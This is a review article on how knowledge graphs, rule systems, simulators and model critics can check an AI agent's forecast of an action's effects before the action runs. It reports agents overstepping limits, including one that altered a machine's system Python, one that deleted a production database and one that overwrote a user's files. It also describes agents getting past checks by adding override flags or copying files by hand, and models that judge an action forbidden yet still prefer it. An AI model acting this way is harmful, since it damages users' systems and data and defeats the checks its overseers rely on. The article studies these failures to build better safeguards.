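# Knowledge graphs, rules and simulators as outside checks on AI agents' forecasts of what their actions will do

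## Agents' forecasts and the outside checks placed on them

An AI agent is a neural system, now usually built on a language model, that chooses actions that change something outside it, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, placing orders or moving a robot's arm. It bases each choice on a forecast of what the action will change, and some forecasts are wrong. An outside check tries to catch the error before the action takes effect. It compares the proposed action, or the forecast behind it, with a store, which is knowledge kept outside the agent in a form people can inspect, such as a graph of facts, a collection of manuals, a set of rules or a simulator.

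An agent is setting up a Python project on a Linux machine, but the project will not run on the machine's default version of Python. The instructions do not mention a virtual environment (a separate Python setup for one project), so the agent changes the version for the whole machine, and the project runs. Later the package manager, which installs and updates the machine's other software, stops working, as do services that relied on the old version. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind and notes that recovery can require reinstalling the system.

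The problem arises because the project shares its Python with the operating system, which the project's own files do not show. *PEP 668* (Thomas, Klose and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to change how Python's tools behave, explains that Linux systems typically ship a single python3 program that people use to run their own code and that the system's software also depends on. Package managers are often Python programs themselves, so a change to the shared Python can disable the tool needed to repair the damage.

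People made this mistake long before agents did. In the bug report *gnome-terminal won't run with python 3.7.3*, Sevison (2019) found that pointing python3 at the newer version stopped Ubuntu's terminal program from starting, and that pointing it back fixed the problem. Ubuntu's developers had known of such faults for years. An April 2007 entry in Launchpad's *python-defaults 2.5.1~rc1-0ubuntu2 source package in Ubuntu* (2007) records a new test for altered Python links, because altering them "breaks stuff in obscure ways". Correct knowledge about the agent's action had thus existed for almost two decades, some of it as working code, but nothing used it to check the agent's command before the command ran.

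### Three ways for a forecast to be wrong

Sometimes the agent cannot carry out the action because a precondition, something that must be true for the action to work, is not met. For example, the agent might call a command with an option that the installed version lacks, or tell a robot to put a candle into a closed basket.

In other cases the action works, but its effect differs from what the agent expected. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an example. He was using an agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. The agent replaced the current file with an older one and then ran the "destroy" command. Grigorev believed this would remove only some newly created resources, but it removed the database, the network and the rest of the production system.

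In the Python case, the agent got the effect it expected, plus a harmful one that surfaced later. Whether this differs from a wrong effect depends on how much the forecast covers. If the agent had also predicted that every other program would keep working as before, its forecast would have been false. But forecasts seldom list what will stay the same, so a check that tests only what the forecast mentions will pass the Python change.

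### Stated and implied forecasts

An agent can write its forecast down, for example by predicting in its reasoning which tests will pass after an edit, but it often acts without stating one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call the choice of an action "inherently anticipatory", since choosing well requires some expectation of what each option will do. Training can leave that expectation in the network's weights without it ever appearing in the agent's text.

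*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides a theorem behind the idea that choices imply forecasts. A world model here is anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The theorem covers an agent that can pursue many different goals of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The procedure is to give the agent either-or goals and record which branch it pursues. Each choice carries information about which branch is likelier to succeed. Enough of these choices yield an estimate of P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). The bound tightens as the agent improves and as its goals get longer. No procedure recovers anything useful from an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its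 very next action. The original proof assumes a fully observed environment and an agent that does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though randomised agents yield a poorer estimate.

This result gives only limited support for checking forecasts. With n = 101 and δ = 0, the formula permits an error of about 1.4 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent. The error can exceed the probability itself, so even a flawless agent's choices need not reflect that outcome at all. The proof also relies on the agent being competent at goals that involve the transition in question. An agent that has only had to get projects running may hold no forecast about package managers. In practice, nobody tests an agent on a long series of hypothetical goals before letting it run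 one command. When the agent states no forecast, a practical check has to work from the action alone and compare the action's likely effects with a fixed requirement.

### What a check consults

A knowledge graph records things as nodes and the relations between them as links. For instance, a link can record that the package manager depends on the system's Python. A check can follow these links from the things an agent's action affects to the things that depend on them.

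Documents contain the same sort of knowledge in sentences. *PEP 668* has everything an agent would have needed in the Python case, but a program must first find and interpret the right passage.

A rule system sets out conditions and their consequences in a form that a program can apply. Ubuntu's test of the Python link is a very small rule system.

A simulator computes what would happen next, using hand-written code, a disposable copy of the real machine or a learned world model. For example, an agent could change the Python installation in the copy and see whether the package manager still starts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, but someone has to know which properties those are. If the copy had no package manager, a Python change that would break it on the real machine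 would look harmless.

### The five steps, and what fails at each

The check follows the same steps for every kind of store. It describes the present state, translates the action and the situation into the store's terms (grounding), derives or looks up the action's effects, compares them with the forecast or with a safety requirement, and returns a verdict.

Terraform has an everyday check of this kind. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes it would make, without making them. A preview of Grigorev's destroy command would have listed the production database, contradicting his expectation that the command would delete only new resources.

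A check can raise a false alarm, questioning or blocking a good action, when its rule is right but its description of the current state is wrong. Before an upgrade, Ubuntu tests whether python3 leads to the default version. On some machines, python3 reaches that version through an intermediate link. The test read only the first link, did not find the name it was looking for, and stopped the upgrade. michael (2012) reported one such refusal in *distupgrade fails if update-altertives used to the set python to currect version*. The fix in Launchpad's *Incorrect symlink checking => Your python3 install is corrupted*, which dates from January 2022, makes the test follow the chain of links to its end.

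Grounding is hard because the same command can be a different action in different circumstances. Installing a package with pip, Python's usual installer, is harmless inside a virtual environment but risky outside one. Under PyPA's *Externally Managed Environments*, the specification that grew out of *PEP 668*, a Linux distributor places a marker file next to the system's Python. Before installing anything, pip exits with an error if the marker exists and pip is running outside a virtual environment. But this check runs only inside pip, so it can't stop an agent that makes a harmful change without calling pip, such as redirecting the python3 link. A bad action that a check lets through is a miss, and this one occurs because the check never receives the action it would need to translate.

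The next step requires the store to have an entry for the action. In rule form, the entry lists the action's preconditions and effects. *SAGE* (2026) lists, for each verb in a simulated household, the facts that must hold before the action and the facts that the action makes true or false. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) applies such entries to a whole plan. It keeps the current state as a set of facts and tests each action's preconditions against them. If the action is possible, it updates the facts; if not, it logs an error. A plan that omits a required action, such as opening a basket, produces an error even if the final state partly matches the goal.

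The entry may be missing or false. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gives the example of the search command grep, which accepts the British spelling "colour" for one of its options. If the store's list of options lacks that spelling, a strict check blocks a valid command. Even a correct entry can fail to help. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) observes that an agent consults optional knowledge only when it recognises a gap, so the knowledge goes unread when the agent needs it but doesn't realise it. The same paper describes a rule against editing an image with other programs, which applies only when the task belongs in the image editor. Quoting the rule without that condition leads an agent to reject acceptable actions.

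An outside check needs a forecast or a requirement to compare against. A stated forecast can be too vague to contradict, and a safety requirement covers only what its writer thought of. A check would catch the Python change only if someone had written down that the package manager should still start afterwards.

A check can then pass the action, question it, block it, or abstain because the store does not settle the case. If it abstains, someone still has to decide whether the action runs; Althoubi's command checker lets it run. Where the evidence comes in degrees, the designer also has to choose a threshold. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) asks a model whether an action should run now and blocks it when the probability of "no" reaches a set value. Lowering that value reduces misses but produces more false alarms. A block also does little to stop an agent that can override it. PyPA requires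 pip to offer an override, and the suggested one is an option called --break-system-packages, which an agent can type as easily as a person can.

### Loud and silent failure

When an agent runs a command with an unsupported option, it reads the error message, corrects the option and tries again. But if the agent asks an editor to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and a line has been added near the top since the agent last read it, the editor overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

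Althoubi calls the first outcome a clean failure and the second a silent one. After a clean failure, the agent still knows the actual state. After a silent failure, it plans its next step from a state that does not exist, and each further step can add damage. Tests and reviewers help only if they happen to check the corrupted part, and an automatic rollback triggered by errors will not run.

An error message doesn't help if the agent misreads it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a July 2025 complaint by product manager Anuraag Gupta about Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. By his account, the agent failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwrote all but one of his files when it tried to move them there. A check on the first move's precondition, that the destination folder exists, would have stopped the agent before it moved any files.

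Similarly, PyPA's marker file for Python packages gives an immediate error and a pointer to virtual environments, instead of allowing breakage that might surface weeks later. If the error is a false alarm, the agent usually loses one step and can try another route. A person could do the same job by approving each action, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers prefer to let the agent act on its own, partly to save time. Human supervision can also fail. Grigorev was watching his agent and let the destroy command run because it seemed logical.

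### Expected, acceptable, and optimised against the check

Whether an action will work as expected and whether anyone should want the result are separate questions, and a check may address only one of them. Althoubi's check tests whether the system can carry out an action validly and unambiguously, so a well-formed command with a terrible effect passes. Chen and colleagues argue that forecasting the next state does not amount to judging its risk, which requires an explicit policy that separates harmless outcomes from dangerous ones. The Python agent's change broke the machine even though it matched the forecast, whereas an installation may bring in a package that nobody expected and do no harm.

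The agents in the cases so far were mistaken, not deceptive. Althoubi assumes this too, and excludes agents that game the check by satisfying it without having the property it is meant to test. Chen and colleagues also assume a non-malicious agent, but they allow for attackers who plant misleading content in its environment. An unintended mistake gets past a check only if it happens to fall where the check is weak.

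When actions are selected for getting past the check, errors concentrate where the check is weak. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part. Training might reward actions that the check passes, or the agent might try a variant each time it is blocked. For example, if pip blocks an installation, the agent might add the override option or copy the package's files into place by hand. Each attempt is an ordinary reaction to an error message, but together the attempts search for errors the check misses. A miss rate measured on mistakes that were not selected this way may therefore be far too low for such an agent.

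## Does a check need knowledge the agent lacks?

Building an outside check and keeping its store up to date takes work. It would be less work to have the agent's own model predict what an action will do before the agent takes it. Many agents already do this. Their language model predicts the result of each possible action, then uses these predictions to rate the actions.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether such predictions improve an agent's choice of action. It used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects, heats, cools or cleans them, and puts them away. At each of 1,590 decision points, the agent chose among four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the highest-rated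 one. A choice counted as correct if it made the remaining route to the goal as short as possible, as calculated by a planning program. Random choice would be correct about 26 per cent of the time.

Chen and Chen tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. When the models rated actions without notes, they chose correctly in 67.7, 85.3 and 85.3 per cent of decisions, respectively. Chen and Chen then attached a note to each action and varied only the notes. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

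| Note attached to each action | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own simulation of what the game would print next | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| What the game really printed next | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| Generic text of the same length as the simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The model's simulations, shuffled among the four actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True observations, shuffled among the four actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
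| True observations with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

True observations helped every model, but none benefited from its own simulations. The other notes were placebos, and their results show why. Generic text barely changed accuracy, so the true observations did not help merely by giving the models more to read. Shuffled notes lowered accuracy, so the models were not ignoring the notes, and a plausible outcome from another action could not replace the right one. Swapping success and failure also lowered accuracy, so the ratings depended on whether a note reported that the action had worked. The models could therefore use a good forecast, but their own simulations did not provide one.

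### Simulations that were wrong or already in use

In one decision, the agent's task was to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent was standing at a bin that held the CD, and Llama at first correctly gave its highest rating, 7.34, to picking the CD up. Llama then simulated going to the bin, where the agent already was. The simulation described the agent arriving and seeing the CD, which raised the rating of this useless move from 6.82 to 7.47 and made it the top choice. The game's real reply to the move was "Nothing happens." When Llama was given that reply as the note instead of its simulation, the rating fell to 5.04.

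Llama's simulations described 86 per cent of impossible actions as having worked. Qwen's and Gemma's did so for 25 and 27 per cent, but they mostly repeated what the models' ratings already reflected. Even without notes, these two models chose an impossible action in fewer than 4 per cent of decisions. When the bare ratings had already put the impossible action last, their simulations flagged it more than 80 per cent of the time. In the other decisions, where a warning would have been more useful, they flagged it only 62 per cent of the time.

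A forecast from another source could supply the knowledge an agent lacks. When Llama read simulations that Qwen had written, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the share of its choices that were impossible fell from 20.7 to 12.5 per cent. Qwen's simulations did not help Gemma, which was about as good as Qwen at telling what was possible. Llama's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models, by 3.3 and 2.5 points. A manual or a learned world model that helps a weak agent may therefore add nothing to a strong one, or may mislead it.

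Chen and Chen also corrected the simulations only on whether the action could be carried out, which raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama, 2.1 for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma. The models could not reliably make this correction themselves. When Llama had to check an action's preconditions before simulating it, it described only 32 per cent of impossible actions as working, but it also labelled about a quarter of the possible ones impossible, and its accuracy did not improve.

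The true observations showed the agent whether its action had worked and also which objects had come into view. When Chen and Chen hid the lists of newly visible objects, Llama kept 7.2 of its 11.0 points, but Qwen and Gemma kept only about 2.5 of their 8. These larger models got most of their benefit from learning what was in places the agent had not yet searched. A rule can require an agent to open a drawer before reaching into it, but only an observation or an up-to-date record shows what the drawer contains.

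### Why repeating known facts can still help

The results changed when the models played whole games, proposing their own actions for up to 40 steps. Qwen succeeded in 81.3 per cent of 134 games when it rated actions alone, 90.3 per cent when it also had its own simulations and 88.8 per cent when it had the true next observations instead. Gemma's figures were 70.9, 76.9 and 77.6 per cent. Llama solved too few games in a pilot run to allow a comparison.

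The simulations were still inaccurate. When Qwen's agent went to a new place because a simulation had put the target object there, it found the object only 32 per cent of the time. That was still twice the rate for first visits without notes, so the guesses reflected some knowledge of where people keep things.

Chen and Chen attribute the gain to the length of the game's history. Given a bare action such as "go to shelf 4", the model has to search the record for what it has already seen there. A simulation puts that information next to the action. Two results support this explanation. Notes that only repeated the agent's last observation at the destination, without predicting anything, raised Qwen's success to 87.3 per cent. Shuffling the simulations among the actions lowered it to 76.1 per cent, so each note had to concern the right action. In one game without notes, Qwen searched twelve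 shelves for a watch, looked in a few other places, and searched the same twelve shelves again. With simulations, it tried more likely places and finished in 16 steps.

Some of this gain may come from the prompts, which showed the models at most the last ten steps. After an agent had searched twelve shelves, the prompt no longer included the first ones, and a note recalling them may have restored that information. Gemma did no better with simulations than when it took its first choice without rating anything, which succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time. Some agents also have less room to improve. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on a related Qwen model of the same size that solved 98.8 per cent of ALFWorld's unseen games without any check.

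The experiment covers one text environment, where an action in a given situation always has the same effect. The simulations run one step ahead, and the models have at most 31 billion parameters. Larger models or simulations of several steps might give different results.

### Critics built on the agent's own model

A check can help even when it adds no knowledge, because a model sometimes has the relevant knowledge but does not use it when it acts. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 328 records in which an agent had done something risky, with a language model simulating the tools. Every model recognised the risk at least 98 per cent of the time from a short, general description of what the agent had done. From the full record, the models recognised it 78 per cent of the time on average. When placed in the same situation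 just before the risky step, they acted safely only 13 per cent of the time. The recognition scores reveal little about false alarms, because every case was risky and a model that called everything risky would have passed both tests.

Tang and colleagues then placed a critic, which runs on the agent's own base model, between the agent and its tools. One call rewrites the situation and the proposed action in general terms, for instance as sending sensitive data without the user's consent. Another call looks for a risk in that description and, if it finds one, returns a criticism so that the agent proposes something else. Across eight models, the critic raised the average share of safe runs from 14 to 69 per cent. With safety guidelines in the agent's prompt and no critic, the share was 45 per cent.

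Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.45 out of 3 for helpfulness with the critic and 1.52 with the guidelines, and the differences were also small for most other models. The critic therefore did not achieve its result by blocking everything. However, language models gave all these scores, and the agents ran on models that are now old.

This critic has no knowledge that the agent lacks. It blocks the action until the model has answered a question about risk, which is not part of the agent's task. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found cases in three open models where the model judged an action forbidden and still preferred it to the alternatives. Altering the network's internal state to push the verdict towards "block" shifted the preference between actions by at most 3.6 per cent as much as an equally strong push aimed at the preference itself. The critic's question can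 therefore matter, because a program outside the model can stop the action whenever the verdict is "block", however weakly the verdict influences the model's own choice.

Newer models still act on risky requests. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of scenarios with the same underlying goal. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27 to 40 per cent when there was none.

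Planning puzzles allow a cleaner test of self-criticism, because a program can verify every plan. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often did worse after criticising their own answers than on their first guess, but improved with a sound external verifier. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for self-criticism, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Self-criticism with a vote among five critiques raised the share of correct plans from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent for feedback from a perfect verifier.

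Bohnet and colleagues also removed parts of the critic's prompt, on puzzles with up to seven blocks. The model's first attempts were right about 56 per cent of the time, and criticism with the full prompt raised this to 79.5 per cent. Removing the rules of the puzzle lowered it to 74.4 per cent. Removing the step-by-step procedure as well (look up the action's preconditions, test whether they hold, write down the new state) lowered it to 64.0 per cent. When the prompt no longer told the model to check each action, it fell to 57.5 per cent. The planner had already received the rules, so the critic added no knowledge. Most of the improvement came from applying the rules to each action in turn.

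Blocksworld suits this method because the prompt contains every relevant fact. The prompt for the agent that changed its machine's Python version did not, so rereading its instructions would not have revealed the danger.

### Searching for evidence against an action

Oh and colleagues let the model search for missing facts. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent correctly confirms the amount and the original guest list, but one guest cancelled by message. A check that only searches for supporting evidence will miss that message.

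The BlackSwan method holds back any code that would change the environment. The model first states what the code should achieve. Before reading anything new, it lists up to five specific ways that statement could be false, then tests these suspicions with read-only actions. If a suspicion proves true, the agent rewrites the code. After three rewrites, the latest version runs even if the check has rejected it.

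The main test was AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps. On its 417 harder tasks, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4 per cent without a check and 84.7 per cent with BlackSwan. The strongest alternative was *ACCORD* (2026), which verifies an action's assumptions by reading from the environment before each change. It reached 69.8 per cent in its own published results and 63.5 per cent in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction.

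BlackSwan does bring in new knowledge. Each check made an average of 0.76 new reads in tasks that succeeded and 0.91 in tasks that failed, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for *ACCORD*. In 53.1 per cent of *ACCORD*'s failures, no check had read from the app where the error lay, compared with 11.3 per cent of BlackSwan's. The agent could have made the same reads at any time, but it lacked a reason to make them until the suspicions supplied one.

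How the model is asked also matters. With the model's reasoning mode off, BlackSwan, which asks how an action could be wrong, completed 81.6 per cent of the harder tasks. A version that asked what had to be true for the action to be right completed 76.0 per cent. When the model did not write its list before testing, both versions completed about 72.7 per cent. Looking for counter-evidence therefore helped only when the model first wrote down what would count as counter-evidence.

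This thoroughness led BlackSwan to reject 54.4 per cent of the actions it checked, against 8.4 per cent for *ACCORD*. On three of the four models tested, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also relies on the agent's model to identify what might go wrong. A read-only command could have shown the Python agent that the package manager used the system's Python, but only if the model had proposed that check.

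### Shared errors

If the agent's model overlooks a danger, a check that uses the same model will probably overlook it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. It applies equally to bad actions. Let p₁ be the share of bad actions that the agent would accept, p₂ the share that the check would pass, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share that gets past both is

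p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying the two rates is correct only when ρ is zero. For example, an agent might accept 10 per cent of 1,000 possible bad actions, and the check might pass 5 per cent of the same 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, 5 bad actions get past both. If the agent accepts every bad action that the check would pass, 50 do. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between different models' answers to true-or-false questions, about 21 do. The check is applied only to the 100 bad actions that the agent proposes, so at this correlation it would miss about 21 per cent of them, even though it misses 5 per cent of bad actions in general.

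Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

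The overlap is larger still when a model checks itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself, even though it was not told who had written it. When the models solved a question again without seeing the first answer, they made the same error 79 per cent of the time. A narrower test worked better, in which the model identified one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then examined the image for that detail with both answers hidden. This caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also overturned 12.1 per cent of the right ones.

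A check might avoid shared errors by using a model from another developer, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that verification improved results least when a model verified its own solutions and most when the verifier came from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues, who used fixed claims instead of the models' own solutions, found little benefit. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. As the first term of the formula shows, a check that makes different errors can let through just as many false claims if it errs more often.

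A useful check must therefore be accurate on the bad actions its agent tends to propose, so its errors must differ from the agent's. Knowledge the agent lacks is one way to achieve this, and a fresh observation of the environment is another. A script that starts the package manager in a copy of the machine can also fail, for example because the copy is out of date, but that fault is unrelated to what the agent's model overlooked. If the agent's own model had written the script, it might have left out the package manager.

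## Checking actions against knowledge graphs and retrieved manuals

The links in a knowledge graph, such as "package manager, depends on, system Python", can record facts that the agent's model never learned or fails to use. An ontology adds general statements about the types of things in the graph and the relations they can have. In one example from *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026), anything with a birth date is a person and no city is a person. With these two statements, a program can reject a request for Dublin's date of birth without any data on birth dates.

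A program can check a forecast by turning the claimed effect into a query. Suppose the agent that changed its machine's Python version had forecast that the change would affect only its own project. The query would ask for everything outside the project that depends on the system's Python. If the results include the package manager, the forecast is in doubt. But the graph shows only that the package manager depends on Python. To judge whether the change will break it, the check also needs a general rule, such as that replacing a program with another version can break whatever depends on it.

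### When a fact is missing

No knowledge graph is complete, so a check needs a way to handle missing facts. It can treat them as false, which is the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which is the open-world assumption. Suppose a rule allows changes to the system's Python only on disposable test machines, and the graph doesn't record whether the agent's machine is disposable. A closed-world check treats the machine as not disposable and blocks the change, while an open-world check gives no verdict.

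The closed-world reading is sometimes the less cautious one. Suppose the rule instead blocks changes to anything that other software depends on, and the link between the package manager and Python is missing from the graph. Under the closed-world reading, nothing depends on Python, so the check passes the change. An open-world check again gives no verdict.

The same problem arises with medicines. *GRAIN* (2026), a system that recommends drugs, relies on databases that contain only known interactions, some taken from voluntary reports of side effects. A combination with no recorded interaction may therefore still be unsafe. One limitation listed for *GRAIN* is that a low rate of recorded interactions shows only that a system avoids known risks.

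OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, uses the open-world reading, which limits the errors its statements can catch. If something with no recorded type has a birth date, a program that follows OWL infers that it is a person. The program reports an error only if this inference contradicts another entry, such as one that lists the thing as a city. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore use the closed-world reading when they turn ontologies into checks, and they also require the ontology to declare every term that a query uses. Both choices catch more errors but cause more false alarms. In one of their examples, the check flags a correct query for Dublin's population because populations are in the data but not in the ontology.

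### OntoAct's rules from maintenance records

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, let some checks pass when facts are missing but require positive evidence in others. They tested their system on repairs in Factorio, a video game about building factories. Each task starts with a factory that has one hidden fault. The agent has a limited number of turns to inspect, open, replace or refill units, or to wait. It also has maintenance logs from earlier faults, none of which record the repair it needs now.

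Before the tasks begin, a language model reads the logs and writes facts and general rules in a vocabulary that Lee and colleagues fixed in advance. Suppose a log records that a machine had stopped, that the storage feeding it was empty with nothing arriving, and that a refill restarted it. The model might write a rule that an empty storage with nothing arriving can explain a stopped machine, and that refilling the storage is the remedy. A program then checks that the rule uses the vocabulary correctly, cites its source, and fits at least one cited repair. If no repair fits, the model gets one chance to correct the rule before the program discards it.

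Suppose that during a task another machine has stopped, the storage that feeds it is empty, and the model proposes the empty storage as the cause. The rule for this explanation requires two readings, no stock and nothing arriving, and the program marks each as true, false or unknown. Here the first is true, but the second is unknown because the agent has not yet inspected the device that delivers material.

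An explanation counts as confirmed when all its readings are true, refuted when any is false, and open otherwise. This one is open until the agent inspects the device. It is confirmed if nothing is arriving, but refuted if material is arriving, even though the storage is empty.

The program also tests the action the model proposes. A violated condition blocks the action, but a missing reading alone does not. The program accepts a repair only if a confirmed explanation calls for that repair on that unit and all of its readings still hold, so a repair with an unread condition lacks support. Inspections need no explanation. This difference pushes the agent to inspect before repairing, but the effect is limited because the model gets two proposals per turn in the factory tasks, and the second runs whatever the verdict.

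Every repair implies a forecast that it will get the factory working again. OntoAct tests the explanation behind that forecast, but does not predict the factory's next state. The table shows results for 36 tasks in medium-sized factories. Each agent had 60 turns per task and ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning mode off.

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Mistaken repairs per task |
|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 83.3 | 2.4 |
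| IfR, which writes rules as ordinary sentences and replans after a failure | 66.7 | 11.9 |
| ReAct, an agent without the logs | 52.8 | 11.3 |
| WALL-E | 36.1 | 10.1 |
| NeSyC | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the reasoning mode on, OntoAct solved 97.2 per cent of tasks and IfR solved 86.1 per cent. IfR still made 9.8 mistaken repairs per task, compared with 0.8 for OntoAct, so the extra reasoning did not replace the check.

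OntoAct and IfR also differ in how they learn rules and form explanations, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the check. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by following individual proposals. On the medium tasks, the program explicitly refuted 139 proposed repairs. Of these, 137 targeted a unit that was not at fault, and the agent withheld or revised all 137 in the same turn. Only 33 were distinct. Some refutations came after the agent had already tried and failed to repair the unit, so in those cases the program was using the outcome of an action instead of anticipating it.

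Many mistakes still got through. Only 29 of the 114 replacements the agent carried out on these tasks were of the faulty unit. By the last turn, the program had refuted 243 of the 244 wrong explanations that Lee and colleagues tracked, but it had also refuted 8 of the 28 that named the right unit.

Lee and colleagues also compared two agents, OntoAct and IfR, in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. They looked only at material requirements that both agents had learned correctly, such as the materials needed to craft a tool. Of OntoAct's 245 first proposals for actions with such requirements, 70 violated one, and the program redirected all 70 before the agent acted. IfR, which had no check at that point, carried out all 20 of its violations, and all 20 failed. This is good evidence that a check can make an agent apply knowledge it already has, although the comparison leaves out the many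 actions for which OntoAct had learned no material requirement.

A language model extracted all of OntoAct's rules. A program tested them against the records, but nobody curated them by hand. The same model then ran the agent, so if it misread a log, the error could affect both the agent and the rules used to check it. The logs were also more reliable than real ones are likely to be, because Lee and colleagues generated them from the same specification as the factories.

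*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin et al., 2026) moves further from a curated store. Its agent extracts facts from its own attempts at a task and keeps those that make its own simulator better at predicting the attempt it has just finished. The agent can therefore keep a false fact that happens to fit that attempt until a later observation contradicts it.

### Learned rules that made agents worse

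NeSyC and WALL-E also check actions against rules that a language model extracted from records. NeSyC writes its rules in a logic-programming language and plans with them. WALL-E turns its rules into short programs that predict whether an action will fail. Lee and colleagues rebuilt both systems for their tests, so the original versions might have done better.

NeSyC made no repairs, so it made no mistaken ones either. On the small and medium factories, it spent all 3,000 of its turns waiting, usually because its planner found no plan that its rules allowed.

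In the seven altered worlds of Mars, the NeSyC agent did nothing in 5,325 of 6,326 turns. One of its rules there required the agent to have a certain tool for every action, not just the one that needs it. The agent starts without the tool, so the rule contradicted the first state of the game. NeSyC corrects its rules when the game refuses a command, but an agent that only waits never has a command refused, so the rule kept the agent from gathering evidence that the rule was wrong.

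WALL-E struggled on the factory tasks because its rules test whether the agent can carry out an action, not whether the action will fix the fault. That test matters a great deal in ALFWorld, the household game from the previous section, where WALL-E completed 129 of 134 tasks, close to OntoAct's 132. In a factory, however, the agent can easily replace a unit that isn't broken. In one task, WALL-E's language model correctly predicted that replacing a locomotive would fail, since the locomotive was not at fault. But none of the rules ruled out the replacement, so the model changed its prediction to success and the agent went ahead. After 60 turns and 11 mistaken repairs, the fault was still there. On the factory tasks as a whole, WALL-E did worse than the agent without any logs.

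### Hand-curated graphs

Few studies measure whether a hand-curated graph catches an agent's wrong forecast before the agent acts. Medicine seems a natural place to look, since prescribing a drug is an action and researchers have catalogued many of its effects. *HEM-Med* (2026) uses a graph linking drugs that may interact, with a severity score for each link. A check could look up every pair of drugs in a proposed prescription, but *HEM-Med* uses the graph while choosing the drugs, so there is no separate proposal to check.

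*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) presents a system that audits finished prescriptions against a pharmaceutical knowledge base, as hospital pharmacists do, and links each fact to its source document. The test cases are real inpatient prescriptions, not an AI agent's actions, and they are annotated with clinical experts' opinions rather than the drugs' observed effects.

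Other medical work tests whether models can answer questions, as in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026), where a model reads a patient's record and facts from a graph, then answers whether a certain drug is contraindicated. Each case with the answer "yes" has a partner with the same record but a different drug, so the model cannot succeed by reading the record alone. For another type of question, the model must say whether something already found in the patient is a listed side effect of the drug. This requires matching a known effect to its cause, whereas a check on actions has to predict the effect. The answers to these questions don't determine whether anyone gives the drug.

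Orzechowski and colleagues measured both misses and false alarms, but only for answers to questions. They used the published ontology of UniProt, a protein database, to check answers from agents built on seven models. The check flagged 18.9 per cent of the wrong answers and 16.8 per cent of the correct ones, so its flags were hardly more accurate than random ones.

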